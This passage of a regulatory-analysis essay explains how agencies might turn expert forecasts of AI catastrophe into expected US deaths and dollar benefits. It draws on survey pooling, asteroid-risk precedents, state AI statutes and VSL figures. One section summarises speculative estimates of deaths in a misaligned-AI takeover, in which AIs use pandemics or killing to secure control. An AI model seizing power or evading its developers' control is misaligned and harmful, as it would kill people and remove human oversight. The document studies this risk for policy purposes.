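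The share of expected deaths that an agency leaves out by counting only extinction depends on whose estimates it uses. Extinction accounts for about half of the experts' expected deaths under a power law (3 of the 5.7 percentage points), but less than a fifth of those expected by the best-scoring superforecasters.

#### Applying the method to the 2026 estimates

The more recent LEAP survey gives only one point on the curve for each scenario, 10% by 2100 if AI progress is rapid and 2% if it is slow. Because it has no estimate for extinction, the expected share of people killed in the rapid scenario could be anywhere from 1% to 10%.

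An agency could narrow this range by using the shape of the 2022 curves. Under a power law, the tournament experts' forecasts imply that a catastrophe would kill 48% of people on average (5.7 ÷ 12), and the superforecasters' forecasts imply 41%. Multiplying by these averages converts LEAP's 10% into an expected share of 4% to 5% of people killed, and its 2% into roughly 0.8% to 1%. The agency would have to disclose that the new figures depend partly on how many survivors different people had expected four years earlier.

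A better solution would be to ask experts about a threshold between the death of a tenth of humanity and extinction. If the tournament experts had also given a 6% chance that at least half of humanity would die, the lowest possible expected share of humanity killed would rise from 3.9% to 5.1%, and the highest would fall from 12% to 9%. That one extra question would cut the range by about half without any assumption about the curve's shape. Rosenberg and colleagues asked a similar question in 2023, about the death of more than 60% of humanity. Their concerned group's median forecast of 32% implies an expected share of at least 19%, whatever the group thought about extinction.

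#### What the calculation leaves out

All these figures exclude disasters that kill less than a tenth of the population. A further 10% chance of an event that killed 5% of people would add half a percentage point to the expected share, or about 41 million deaths. Extending the power law to smaller events isn't a safe way to include them, because the experts' curve would give probabilities above 100% for death tolls below about 0.3% of the population.

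Whether a survey's threshold counts ordinary deaths matters less. If a 10% threshold includes the 4% of people who would die within five years anyway, the AI catastrophe has to kill only about 6%. The lower limit for the tournament experts would then fall from 3.9% to about 3.5%. For LEAP's rapid scenario, which has no extinction estimate to raise the lower limit, it would fall from 1% to 0.6%.

The calculation also subtracts one group median from another, which is only an approximation. Imagine three experts who give these estimates:

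- 12% for the death of a tenth of humanity and 1% for extinction
- 5% and 4%
- 30% and 3%

Subtracting one median from another doesn't necessarily give the median difference. The medians here are 12% for catastrophe and 3% for extinction, which differ by 9 percentage points, but the three experts' own figures for a catastrophe with survivors are 11%, 1% and 27%, with a median of 11%. The expert with the median answer to one question may not have the median answer to the other. In the tournament, the two questions also had slightly different numbers of expert respondents. Means avoid this problem when the same people answer both questions, because the difference between the means then equals the mean difference. With the individual answers, an agency could calculate an expected share for each forecaster before combining them.

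### Estimates that combine extinction with disempowerment

The exceedance curve doesn't work for the survey by Grace and colleagues, because its combined outcome of extinction or permanent disempowerment has no minimum death toll. The agency needs two further numbers. If p is the probability of the combined outcome, s is the share of that probability that belongs to extinction, and d is the average share of people killed in the other cases, then:

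expected share killed = p × [s + (1 − s)d]

Everyone dies in the extinction cases, so they contribute s. The remaining cases contribute their share of the probability, 1 − s, multiplied by the average fraction of humanity killed in them. Multiplying the sum of these contributions by the survey's median of 5% gives the expected share of humanity killed. It ranges from zero, if there is no extinction and disempowerment kills nobody, to 5%, if everyone dies in every case. If extinction makes up a tenth of the probability and everyone survives disempowerment, the expected share is 0.5%. If extinction makes up half and disempowerment kills half of humanity on average, it is 3.75%.

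The survey didn't ask about s or d. The few published guesses are for a related event, an AI takeover.

#### How many people might die in an AI takeover

One of the most detailed estimates comes from Ryan Greenblatt's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, published by Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. He guesses that if misaligned AIs seized effectively all power, about half of the people alive would die, with a 25% chance of extinction. He calls the notes low-effort and the subject very speculative.

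Greenblatt expects most of the deaths to come from industrial growth. AIs with complete control might build on such a scale that they boiled the oceans or took the biosphere apart for materials. If they had no reason to protect people, everyone would die as a side effect. But Greenblatt thinks protecting people would probably delay this growth by less than a month and require less than a billionth of the resources the AIs could eventually use.

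Even a very weak motive might be enough for the AIs to keep humans alive. Greenblatt puts the chance that they would have such a motive at about 85%. Training might have given them some concern for people, or other powerful beings, such as aliens, might reward them for keeping humans alive. He gives a 20% chance that a weak motive would fail, perhaps because the AIs were impatient, were competing with one another, or never got around to acting on it. The chance that the motive exists and is sufficient is therefore 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68, or roughly 70%. After allowing for stronger motives and for AIs that don't want rapid growth, he estimates a 25% chance that industrial growth kills a large fraction of humanity, including a 15% chance of extinction.

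The takeover itself could also kill people. AIs might use a pandemic to weaken human resistance, or kill most people afterward to make their control more secure. Failed takeover attempts by other AIs could kill more. If industrial growth doesn't cause extinction, Greenblatt expects these causes to kill about 25% of people on average, with a 5% chance of killing everyone. He adds a smaller risk that the AIs want to kill people or alter them beyond recognition, with an 8% chance of many deaths and a 4% chance of extinction.

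Taken together, these give roughly a 25% chance of extinction. In the other 75% of cases, about 35% of people die on average. In the notation above, s is 0.25 and d is 0.35:

0.25 + (0.75 × 0.35) ≈ 0.51

Applying this to the 5% from the survey of AI researchers gives an expected share of about 2.6%, or 210 million deaths. This result is uncertain because the survey's outcome is broader than Greenblatt's takeover. It could include the gradual loss of control that Sienicki and Sienicki describe, which need not kill anyone. If that accounted for half of the 5%, the expected share would fall to about 1.3%.

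Greenblatt's definitions also differ from those a regulator would use. He counts a person as dead if an AI, without their informed consent, changes them so much that they are effectively someone else. Copying a person's brain into a computer also counts as death if the person would object on reflection. His definition of extinction allows it to take up to 300 years after the takeover, although he expects most of the deaths within the first few years. An agency couldn't verify some of these deaths from death records, and it would have to exclude any that occur after 2100 from an estimate that ends that year.

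#### Objections to the estimate

The result depends heavily on the 85% chance that AIs would have some motive to keep people alive. A commenter on the Redwood Research post accepted the structure of the argument but put this chance at no more than 10–15%. The commenter argued that an AI would really care about humans only if alignment work went very well, in which case there would probably be no takeover, and that partly successful training would be more likely to produce an AI that wanted a crude substitute, such as simulated people who constantly praise it. Using 15% instead of 85% lowers the chance that a weak motive exists and is sufficient from 68% to 12%, and industrial growth would then probably kill nearly everyone. If nine in ten takeovers led to extinction, the survey's 5% would convert to expected deaths of at least 4.5% of the population.

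Another objection, from the discussion thread *I think there's a fallacy in going from "slight caring"*, is that if very weak motives can decide what happens to the Earth, a weak preference for using the planet in some other way could matter as well. The reply is that keeping humans alive takes so few resources that an AI could often satisfy both preferences. It might, for example, move people into shelters and use the rest of the planet for something else. This reply is more convincing about how many people would survive than about how well they would live.

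A comment on *But why would the AI kill us?* describes billions of deaths in a takeover as "more like a 50% than a 99% chance", which is similar to Greenblatt's conclusion. But the two estimates measure different things. If "billions" means at least two billion, a 50% chance of that toll is consistent with an expected share of humanity killed anywhere from 12% to 62%. The comment also relies on the same argument that sparing people would take few resources, so an agency shouldn't treat it as independent support for Greenblatt's figure.

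In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin disagrees with Greenblatt about intermediate death tolls. He expects either relatively few deaths or extinction. He argues that people would fight back, so AIs couldn't kill them slowly and incidentally by building factories unless the AIs had already disabled all resistance almost instantly. He compares this to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody. About half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, and few kill an intermediate share.

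Levin's view could leave expected deaths almost unchanged. If half of takeovers killed everyone and the rest killed nobody, s would be 0.5, d would be zero, and the expected share of people killed would be 50%, close to Greenblatt's 51%. But extinction would be twice as likely as in Greenblatt's forecast. An agency that counted only deaths would see almost no difference between the two forecasts, while one that gave extra weight to extinction would find Levin's much worse.

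The tournament forecasts offer some evidence against such a sharp division. The experts' medians imply that about three-quarters of the catastrophes that kill at least a tenth of humanity would not cause extinction. However, the tournament's definition does not count an event with 10,000 survivors as extinction, so some of the experts may have been imagining the near-total death tolls that Levin expects.

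### From world deaths to US deaths

The main column of a regulatory analysis needs deaths in the United States. The simplest approach is to assume equal risk, meaning that an American is as likely to die in the catastrophe as anyone else:

expected US deaths = expected share killed × US population

Applying the tournament experts' power-law figure of 5.7% to 340 million US residents gives about 19 million expected US deaths by 2100. The superforecasters' figure gives about 3 million. Outside the US, the experts' figure gives roughly 450 million expected deaths.

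A rule would prevent only some of these deaths. In the earlier example, cutting the probability of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points prevents 34,000 expected US deaths if the catastrophe kills exactly a tenth of people, and 340,000 if it kills everyone. If the rule reduces small and large catastrophes in the same proportion, and the average catastrophe kills 48% of people, it prevents about 160,000. The agency therefore has to consider which catastrophes its rule would stop. Security rules for biology laboratories might mainly prevent pandemics with many survivors, while limits on highly autonomous AI might do more to prevent takeovers.

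The equal-risk assumption is exact for extinction and becomes less reliable as the share of survivors grows. Americans are about 4% of humanity, so any event that spares at least that share could in principle spare them all, and even an event that kills a tenth of humanity could kill them all. If the agency assumes nothing about where people die, the tournament experts' medians imply only that expected US deaths are between 10 million (3% of 340 million) and 41 million (12%). With equal risk, the range is 13 million to 41 million. Dropping the assumption widens the range by only 3 million because extinction risk alone accounts for 10 million expected US deaths.

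The assumed death toll matters far more when an estimate doesn't include an extinction figure. LEAP's 10% for rapid progress is compatible with anywhere from zero to 34 million expected US deaths.

U.S. residents may face a higher or lower risk than people elsewhere. The United States has many of the leading AI companies and data centers, so an AI trying to take control might act there first. A war over AI could also make the country a target, and countries that depend heavily on automated systems might suffer more if those systems failed. On the other hand, U.S. wealth and medical care might leave its residents better protected from a pandemic or a collapse in world trade than people in poorer countries.

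An agency with evidence on these points could adjust the part of the estimate that comes from catastrophes with survivors, but not the part that comes from extinction. Under the experts' power law, extinction contributes 3 percentage points of the expected share and other catastrophes contribute 2.7. If Americans faced half the average risk in those other catastrophes, the US figure would be 3% + (0.5 × 2.7%), or about 4.4%, and expected US deaths would fall from 19 million to 15 million.

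### A precedent in asteroid research

NASA's *Study to Determine the Feasibility of Extending the Search for Near-Earth Objects* (2003) made the same kind of conversion to compare the costs and benefits of telescopes that could find dangerous asteroids. It estimated how often asteroids of each size hit the Earth and what share of the world's population each would kill through its effects on the climate. In the central case, the share was 10% for an asteroid about 1.6 kilometers across and 20% for one of 2 kilometers, rising to 90% for one of about 10 kilometers.

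The team estimated average yearly deaths for each asteroid size by multiplying the yearly frequency of impacts, the share of people an impact would kill and the world population. An asteroid about 2 kilometers wide hits roughly once every 5.6 million years. If it killed 20% of 6 billion people, 1.2 billion would die, which averages about 210 deaths a year over the long run. Adding the other asteroid sizes brought the total to 1,011 deaths a year.

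Nobody has observed an impact of this kind in recorded history, so the shares were informed guesses. To allow for this, the team assumed that each level of harm might require either a quarter or four times the impact energy in the central case. With the impact frequencies unchanged, the total ranged from 322 to 3,065 deaths a year, almost a factor of ten. Astronomers can estimate those frequencies by counting asteroids and craters. An AI analysis would involve similar uncertainty about the share killed and much greater uncertainty about the probability.

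NASA also published what amounts to an exceedance curve for the blast damage from asteroids that hit land. The team simulated impacts across a detailed map of the world's population and counted the people within range. It expected an impact with more than 10 deaths about every 1,500 years, one with more than 100,000 about every 9,700 years, and one with more than 10 million about every 1.6 million years. Only about a quarter of impacts would kill anyone. An annual average doesn't show that almost every year has no deaths and a very rare year has millions.

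#### Adding up different kinds of harm

The study also valued people who would probably survive as if they had died. The team estimated that about 293 "casualties" a year would remain after existing surveys had found most of the largest asteroids. More than half of these came from tsunamis, but the tsunami figure counted everyone living in the flooded area, most of whom would probably escape. The team meant the figure as a stand-in for property damage and suggested that actual deaths might be about 10% of it, which would bring the total closer to 150 deaths a year. The team acknowledged the problem but still valued the casualties as lives in its cost-benefit analysis. An agency could easily make a similar mistake in an AI analysis by counting everyone affected by disempowerment as dead.

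Later estimates changed considerably. Stokes, Barbee and colleagues (2017), in *Update to Determine the Feasibility of Enhancing the Search and Characterization*, used better models of impact damage and put the remaining risk at about 180 casualties a year. About 95% of this came from the global effects of large impacts, up from 30% in the 2003 study, and tsunamis contributed almost nothing. The National Academies' *Defending Planet Earth* (2010) gives an expected toll of 91 deaths a year, about half of them from impacts large enough to cause a global catastrophe. It warns that this figure assumes a global catastrophe could be caused by an asteroid much smaller than 3 kilometers across, the best estimate of the minimum size at the time.

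#### Deaths in one country

The asteroid studies are a weaker precedent for counting US deaths. NASA counted casualties worldwide and valued them at a world average or, in alternative cases, at the higher US figure. Stokes and colleagues also used a worldwide value, reasoning that an asteroid could hit anywhere. NASA was choosing telescopes, not writing a regulation, so it didn't have to count US residents separately.

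The equal-risk assumption would be easy to add. Boslough (2019), in *Uncertainty and Risk*, puts the US share of the world's population at 5%, so under that assumption about 50 of the 1,011 annual deaths would be American. He repeats a colleague's half-joking remark that 95% of NASA's spending on planetary defense is therefore "foreign aid". Boslough considers expected deaths per year a flawed and confusing measure because it can't account for irreplaceable losses or the way one loss leads to others. But he grants that it is fairly easy to estimate and applies to victims everywhere, regardless of citizenship.

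Even for asteroids, assuming equal risk across countries is reasonable only for the largest impacts, whose climate effects would reach every country. To identify which nations should be concerned about smaller impacts, *Global Impact Distribution of Asteroids and Affected Population* (Rumpf, Lewis and Atkinson, 2015) maps 261 corridors where observed asteroids could hit the Earth before 2100. A country's risk from a local impact depends on where these corridors run and how many people live beneath them. An AI agency has no equivalent map. It could estimate US deaths from a pandemic, a war or an infrastructure failure by constructing scenarios for each, but the scenarios would rest on judgment.

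An agency could also divide its estimate of expected deaths from AI into deaths from extinction and deaths from catastrophes with survivors. Newberry did something similar for asteroids in *How cost effective are efforts to detect near Earth Objects*, estimating the benefit of detection programs once assuming that asteroids pose a real risk of extinction and once assuming that they could cause only a catastrophic loss of life. Of the 19 million expected US deaths implied by the tournament experts' power-law curve, about 10 million come from extinction and 9 million from catastrophes with survivors. The extinction figure depends only on the extinction forecast, while the other also depends on the shape of the curve and on the assumption that Americans face the same risk as everyone else.

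## Choosing one endpoint and pooling estimates on it

Pooling means combining probability estimates from several people or studies into one, which only makes sense if the estimates are for the same outcome. The earlier figures of 3%, 5% and 10% average 6%, but they are for three different outcomes, so it is unclear which outcome the 6% refers to. If it is the chance that everyone dies, it implies 20 million expected US deaths. If it is the chance that exactly a tenth of Americans die, it implies 2 million. The average also depends on which estimates the agency happens to find. Adding a second study that put extinction at 3% would lower the average to 5.25%, even if none of the existing estimates had changed.

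### Pooling first or converting first

An agency can avoid this problem by pooling the estimates for each outcome separately and then using an exceedance curve to convert the pooled figures into expected deaths. Alternatively, it can convert each forecaster's estimates into expected deaths and then pool the results.

The order of converting and pooling can change the result, as the three imaginary experts from the previous section show. They gave probabilities of 12%, 5% and 30% for the death of a tenth of humanity, and 1%, 4% and 3% for extinction. If every catastrophe with survivors kills exactly a tenth of people, these probabilities convert to expected shares killed of 2.1%, 4.1% and 5.7%, with a mean of 4.0%. Averaging the probabilities before converting also gives 4.0%. Using medians gives 4.1% if the agency converts first and 3.9% if it pools first. If the agency instead fits a power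 law to each expert's answers, even the means differ, at 6.0% if it converts first and 6.3% if it pools first.

Converting first is better when the agency has the individual answers, because it keeps each person's estimates together. In its LEAP survey, for example, the Forecasting Research Institute calculated each expert's ratio of AI risk to the risk of a global catastrophe from any cause, and then took the median ratio. The median for this century was about 67% if AI progress is rapid and about 30% if it is slow.

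Most published surveys give only one median per question, which often leaves pooling first as the only option within a survey. But an agency can still convert each survey's result before combining it with others. Take the three figures that average 6%:

- The 10% for the death of a tenth of humanity becomes an expected share of 4.8%, if the average catastrophe kills 48% of people, as the 2022 tournament experts' forecasts imply under a power law.
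- The 5% for extinction or disempowerment becomes 2.6% with Greenblatt's guesses about an AI takeover.
- The 3% for extinction becomes 5.7% after adding catastrophes with survivors in the same proportion as the tournament experts.

The mean is 4.4%, or about 15 million expected US deaths. This figure has a definite meaning, unlike the 6%, but all three conversions depend on guesses about how many people would survive.

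### Three ways to average

Around 2024, six members of Samotsvety, a forecasting group, estimated the probability that AI would cause more than a million deaths in any one of the next ten years. Their answers were 1%, 2%, 10%, 16%, 35% and 40%. There are three common ways to pool them:

- **Arithmetic mean.** Add the answers and divide by six. The result is 17.3%.
- **Median.** Take the middle of the ranked answers, here halfway between 10% and 16%. The result is 13%.
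- **Geometric mean of odds.** Convert each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), so that 10% becomes 0.111. Multiply the six odds together, take the sixth root, which is 0.108, and convert it back into a probability: 0.108/1.108 = 9.7%. This is the figure Samotsvety published.

The arithmetic mean is almost 1.8 times the geometric mean of odds. If a rule removed a fixed proportion of the risk, its estimated benefit would differ by the same factor. Changing one answer shows what each method is sensitive to:

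| Answers | Arithmetic mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 17.3% | 13% | 9.7% |
| Lowest answer falls from 1% to one in a million | 17.2% | 13% | 2.3% |
| Highest answer rises from 40% to 90% | 25.7% | 13% | 14.3% |

One very low answer can greatly reduce the geometric mean of odds, and a single answer of zero makes it zero. This matters in practice because the middle 90% of answers in the survey by Grace and colleagues started at 0%. An analyst would have to replace the zeros with some small number, and the choice of number would affect the result.

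### Why cost-benefit analysis calls for a mean

Cost-benefit analysis uses expected values, and expected deaths rise in proportion to probability. Suppose an agency believes that one of the six Samotsvety forecasters is right but has no idea which. It should give each a one-in-six chance of being right, which makes the overall probability the arithmetic mean of their estimates, 17.3%.

The blog post *Average probabilities, not log odds* makes this argument and adds that pooling by the geometric mean of odds can produce probabilities that don't add up to 100%. If exactly one of three events must happen, and each of three experts gives a different event 50% and the other two 25% each, the geometric mean of odds gives every event 32.5%, for a total of about 97%. An agency would run into this problem if it pooled extinction, catastrophe with survivors and no catastrophe separately. A commenter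 suggests rescaling the results to add up to 100%. The author replies that the pooled probability of one event would then depend on whether anyone had asked about the others. Arithmetic means always add up correctly if the same people answer every question.

Taking the median can discard most of the expected harm. Suppose nine forecasters put the chance of extinction at 0.1% and a tenth puts it at 20%. The median is 0.1%, or 340,000 expected US deaths, and it would be the same if the tenth forecaster had said 0.2%. The mean is 2.09%, or 7.1 million expected deaths.

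This example also shows the weakness of the mean, since one person's estimate accounts for 96% of it. A comment on the post imagines nine people who put the chance of winning a lottery at one in 100 million and a tenth who puts it at one in ten. The mean is about one in 100, which makes a cheap ticket look like a bargain. Another commenter applies the same numbers to the question of whether you will catch a virus containing a certain genetic sequence within a year. Nine people see a long sequence and assume that a match is very unlikely, but the tenth looks it up and finds it in every known variant of the COVID-19 virus. Because the numbers are the same in both cases, only the reasons behind the answers can show that the outlier is wrong about the lottery and right about the virus. An agency should therefore ask forecasters with extreme answers to explain them before it decides how much weight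 those answers deserve.

Some evidence counts against using the mean for forecasting. Commenters on the post report that on Metaculus, a forecasting website, both the median and the average of log odds (equivalent to the geometric mean of odds) have been more accurate. One commenter also simulated experts who learn about an event at different times. Averaging log odds did better than the mean because the experts with the most extreme forecasts tended to be the best informed. It's unclear whether the same is true of experts with extreme forecasts about AI risk, and no forecasting record includes a catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity.

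The arithmetic mean is the best choice for the main estimate because it matches the quantity the agency is trying to calculate. The agency should also report the benefit under the other two methods, and under a mean that leaves out the highest and lowest tenth of answers, so readers can see whether the rule passes only because of a few very high forecasts.

Calculating an expected value requires individual answers or published means. LEAP's headline results are medians, so even a careful conversion of them doesn't give an expected value. Saeri and colleagues report means with confidence intervals, including 21.5% for catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities (95% interval 16.9% to 26.4%). That interval reflects uncertainty about the experts' average opinion, and the experts could all be wrong by much more. Saeri and colleagues describe their figures as summaries of belief, not calibrated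 frequencies.

### Shared sources and overlapping respondents

Ten surveys provide much less information than ten independent opinions if their respondents overlap or have read the same arguments. One Samotsvety forecaster, for example, cited a Metaculus forecast that AI had a 5% chance of killing a tenth of humanity by 2100. An agency that pooled Samotsvety's estimate with Metaculus's would count some of the same information twice.

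Statisticians have a simple formula for the loss. If n estimates are equally reliable and the correlation between any two estimates' errors is r, they are worth this many independent estimates:

n / [1 + (n − 1)r]

If the correlation between surveys is 0.5, ten surveys provide as much information as 1.8 independent ones, and adding more could never raise that figure above two. Nobody has measured the correlation for AI forecasts, but it is probably substantial.

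Surveys may also share respondents. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports 111 responses to a survey emailed to 1,090 people. Most of those people had published at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference that the survey by Grace and colleagues also drew on, so some researchers may have answered both. An agency should therefore give less weight to surveys of the same population. It should also pool the answers within each survey before pooling across surveys. Otherwise, a survey of 1,321 researchers would have 44 times the weight of a panel of 30.

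The mix of respondents also matters, because experts' beliefs about AI seem to form two clusters. Field found that one group sees AI as a tool people can control, and tends to believe that people can simply turn off a misbehaving system. The other sees future AI as an agent that might resist control. Asked whether catastrophic risks from AI are overstated, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. Safety researchers made up only 9% of the sample, and a panel with more of them would probably have expressed much more worry.

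The 2023 adversarial collaboration shows how large this effect could be. If every panelist gave their group's median estimate for existential catastrophe (20% for the concerned and 0.12% for the skeptics), the mean would be about 10% for an evenly split panel and 2.1% for a panel with nine skeptics for every concerned member. No mix is neutral, so the agency has to choose one and defend it.

Averaging can also fail when experts have different evidence. Suppose two experts both start at 50%, and each finds separate evidence that lowers their estimate to 25%. Someone who had both pieces of evidence would arrive at 10%, which is lower than any average of the two estimates. This is a good reason to let experts exchange evidence before they give their final estimates.

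### Weighting slow and rapid AI progress

LEAP's medians for the death of a tenth of humanity by 2100 are 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. If w is the probability of rapid progress and there are only these two scenarios, the overall probability is:

(w × 10%) + [(1 − w) × 2%] = 2% + (w × 8%)

A 25% chance of rapid progress gives 4%, and a 75% chance gives 8%. The Forecasting Research Institute didn't publish scenario weights with these results, so the agency would need to get them elsewhere.

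Ideally, the weights would come from the people who made the forecasts. Two experts might both put the risk at 2% if progress is slow, but disagree about rapid progress. One thinks it has an 80% chance of happening and would raise the risk to 18%. The other thinks it has a 20% chance and would leave the risk at 2%. Their overall estimates are 14.8% and 2%, with a mean of 8.4%. Averaging their answers to each question first gives a 50% chance of rapid progress and a 10% risk if it happens, for an overall estimate of 6%. This estimate is lower because averaging each answer separately ignores that the expert who thinks rapid progress is more likely also thinks it is more dangerous.

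A member of Samotsvety gave a complete set of numbers for the million-death question: a 40% chance of superintelligent AI within ten years, a 70% chance of a million deaths if it arrives, and a 20% chance if it doesn't.

(0.4 × 0.7) + (0.6 × 0.2) = 0.40

This matches the highest of the group's six answers. The forecaster assumed that wars fought with AI would count, while another commenter was unsure whether they would. Part of the gap between 1% and 40% may therefore come from forecasters reading the question differently, which no pooling method can correct.

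The scenario weights also matter if the rule would slow AI down. Under LEAP's medians, a rule that cut the chance of rapid progress from 75% to 65% would lower the risk by 2100 from 8% to 7.2%, even if it made neither scenario safer. This assumes that speed causes the extra risk in the rapid scenario. Many LEAP respondents thought it did, because faster progress leaves less time for policy and society to adapt.

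### What the law counts as catastrophic

An agency also has to consider what Congress has told it to prevent. No federal law defines catastrophic risk from AI for this purpose, but state laws and federal bills do, and their thresholds are far lower than those in the surveys.

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's most advanced models will materially contribute to either of these:

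- the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people
- more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property

The harm must arise from a single incident in which a model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evades the control of its developer or user, or commits certain acts without meaningful human oversight. Those acts are cyberattacks and anything that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. Lawful activity by the federal government doesn't count, so the definition could leave out deaths in a war that the US military fought with AI. The figure of 50 was a political choice. It was 100 in an earlier draft, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

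New York's RAISE Act uses the same thresholds and the same three kinds of conduct. The State Senate's bill text adds that a fall in share prices doesn't count as property damage. Without that exclusion, a stock market decline could meet the $1 billion threshold. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois has also passed a law on advanced AI, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares it with the other two.

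Federal proposals have followed the states closely. According to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), the FRONTIER Act as introduced in July covers at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. It adds help with cyber weapons to the list of conduct. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that the draft Great American AI Act, a broader proposal, drops the single-incident requirement. That could allow a regulator to add up the harm from many smaller events. The European Union's approach is wider still, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that it includes disruption of infrastructure, violations of rights and environmental harm.

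By early December 2026, Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act and two stronger proposals had appeared. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would set binding safety standards and let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow. None of the three is law. If one passes, the definitions in its final text would set the mandate of any agency acting under it.

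These thresholds are far below the outcomes in the main surveys. If a tenth of humanity died, the death toll would be about 16 million times the 50 in the statutes. In California and New York, an incident with 51 serious injuries and no deaths would qualify. Evidence about events near the statutory thresholds is weak evidence about human extinction, and Sienicki and Sienicki stress that the claim that AI could cause severe disruption is much weaker than the claim that it could cause extinction.

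The closest survey question is LEAP's, in which experts gave a 62% chance of an event causing at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. It doesn't match the statutes because its financial threshold is 100 times higher and it leaves out injuries, both of which lower the probability of its event relative to the statutory one. But the statutes cover only certain conduct by the most advanced models, which lowers the probability of the statutory event.

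The statutory definitions also include much larger disasters, as long as they arise in one of the listed ways, and those disasters account for most of the expected deaths. A 62% chance of an event that kills exactly 50 people means 31 expected deaths. A 1% chance that a tenth of humanity dies, which is LEAP's median for 2050 if progress is slow, means 8.2 million. The probability of crossing the statutory threshold is therefore almost useless for estimating the harm a rule might prevent.

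### Comparing five endpoints

The table compares five candidate endpoints on whether forecasters have estimated them, whether they capture severity, whether the VSL can be used to price them, and whether they match the mandate that current state laws and the July federal bill suggest.

| Endpoint | Have forecasters estimated it? | Does it capture severity? | Can the VSL price it? | Does it match the mandate? |
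|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Yes, but mostly in 2022 or earlier | Only the worst outcome | Yes, since the death toll is known | Much too narrow |
| A billion deaths | Rarely; one survey in 2008 | Sets a minimum | Only with assumptions about severity and US deaths | Too narrow |
| Death of a tenth of the population | Yes, in 2022 and 2026 | Sets a minimum | Only with the same assumptions | Too narrow |
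| Statutory threshold | Only roughly | No; covers anything from 51 injuries to extinction | Partly; it mixes deaths, injuries and property | Yes |
| Expected US deaths | No; the agency must calculate them | Yes, as an average | Yes | Yes, if limited to the events the law covers |

Extinction is the easiest endpoint to convert, but it leaves out about half of the expected deaths in the tournament experts' forecasts and a larger share in the superforecasters'. A billion deaths has little advantage over a tenth of the population, because the two are close in size (12% and 10% of people alive today) and there are far more forecasts for a tenth.

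Expected US deaths is the best basis for the dollar estimate. It reflects both probability and severity, fits the domestic focus of the 2003 Circular A-4, and is the quantity that the VSL prices. Its main weakness is that it isn't an event that anyone can later verify. It also treats a 1% chance of losing all 340 million Americans as equal to the certain loss of 3.4 million. The agency should therefore collect forecasts for events that investigators could verify, such as the death of a tenth of the population, and use them to calculate expected US deaths. Publishing the exceedance curve as well would show how much of the total comes from extinction.

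The statute still determines which events belong in the calculation. If it covers only incidents in which a model evades control, assists with a weapon or commits a crime, the agency should ask about deaths from those causes. A survey figure for all AI catastrophes would include some that the rule cannot prevent.

### Asking experts afresh

No existing survey collects estimates of US deaths from AI with and without a particular rule. An agency could commission one, and EPA set a precedent with its work on fine particles, the microscopic pollution that causes most of the deaths in its air quality analyses. To calculate the benefits of reducing these particles, EPA needed to know how much adult mortality falls when their concentration falls by one microgram per cubic meter. In 2006 it published the results of interviews with 12 experts on this question. Each expert gave a range of values with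 probabilities, and EPA reported the benefits implied by each expert's answers separately in its analysis of that year's new particle standards.

The precedent supports the method more than it supports the reliability of the answers. The pollution experts could draw on long-running studies that compared death rates in cleaner and dirtier cities. AI experts have no past catastrophes to study, so a new survey would make their forecasts more relevant without necessarily making them more accurate.

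Saeri and colleagues have shown that a large survey on a stated AI outcome is feasible, but their study also shows why the wording needs care. Their experts divided probability among five levels of severity. As the paper summarizes the levels, "severe" financial losses stop at $10 billion and "catastrophic" ones start above $100 billion, so a $50 billion loss has no clear place. The experts also struggled with a question about the welfare of AI systems, because none of the listed harms applied directly to AI. Several said their ratings reflected confusion about the framing more than a judgment about the risk.

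A survey for a regulatory analysis should avoid gaps and ask for the quantities that the calculation uses:

- the probability that AI kills at least 50 people, a million people, a tenth of the US population, half of it and all of it, excluding deaths that would have happened anyway
- the same probabilities for several periods, such as before 2035 and from 2035 to 2050, so that the agency can discount the benefits
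- the same probabilities with the proposed rule in force, with the text of the rule attached
- the probability of slow and rapid AI progress, and the risk in each case

The agency should recruit people from both clusters that Field found, let them exchange evidence, and publish every answer without names. It could then show the benefit that each expert's forecasts imply, as the particle analysis does. Readers would see whether the rule is worth its cost under most experts' forecasts or only a few.

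## Putting a dollar value on the expected deaths

In the earlier example, a rule that cuts the probability of an AI catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points prevents about 160,000 expected US deaths if the average catastrophe kills 48% of people. At a VSL of $14.1 million, close to what US agencies now use, the benefit is about $2.3 trillion before discounting. The benefit would be ten times as large if the catastrophe were extinction rather than the death of a tenth of Americans, while the highest VSL that the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) recommends is just over three times the lowest.

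### The agencies' current figures

*HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley, 2026) gives a central value of a statistical life (VSL) of $14.1 million for deaths prevented in 2026, with a low estimate of $6.6 million and a high estimate of $21.5 million. The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021, figures since updated) gives $14.2 million. Both central figures are in 2025 dollars.

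Most of the evidence on the value of a statistical life (VSL) comes from wages. Suppose two jobs are alike except that one carries an extra 1-in-10,000 risk of death each year and pays $1,400 more. Workers who take the riskier job accept $1,400 for that risk, which implies a VSL of $14 million. Real jobs differ in many other ways, so economists use statistical methods to separate the premium for risk from the effects of skill, industry and location. The other main method is to ask people in surveys how much they would pay for a small cut in their risk of death.

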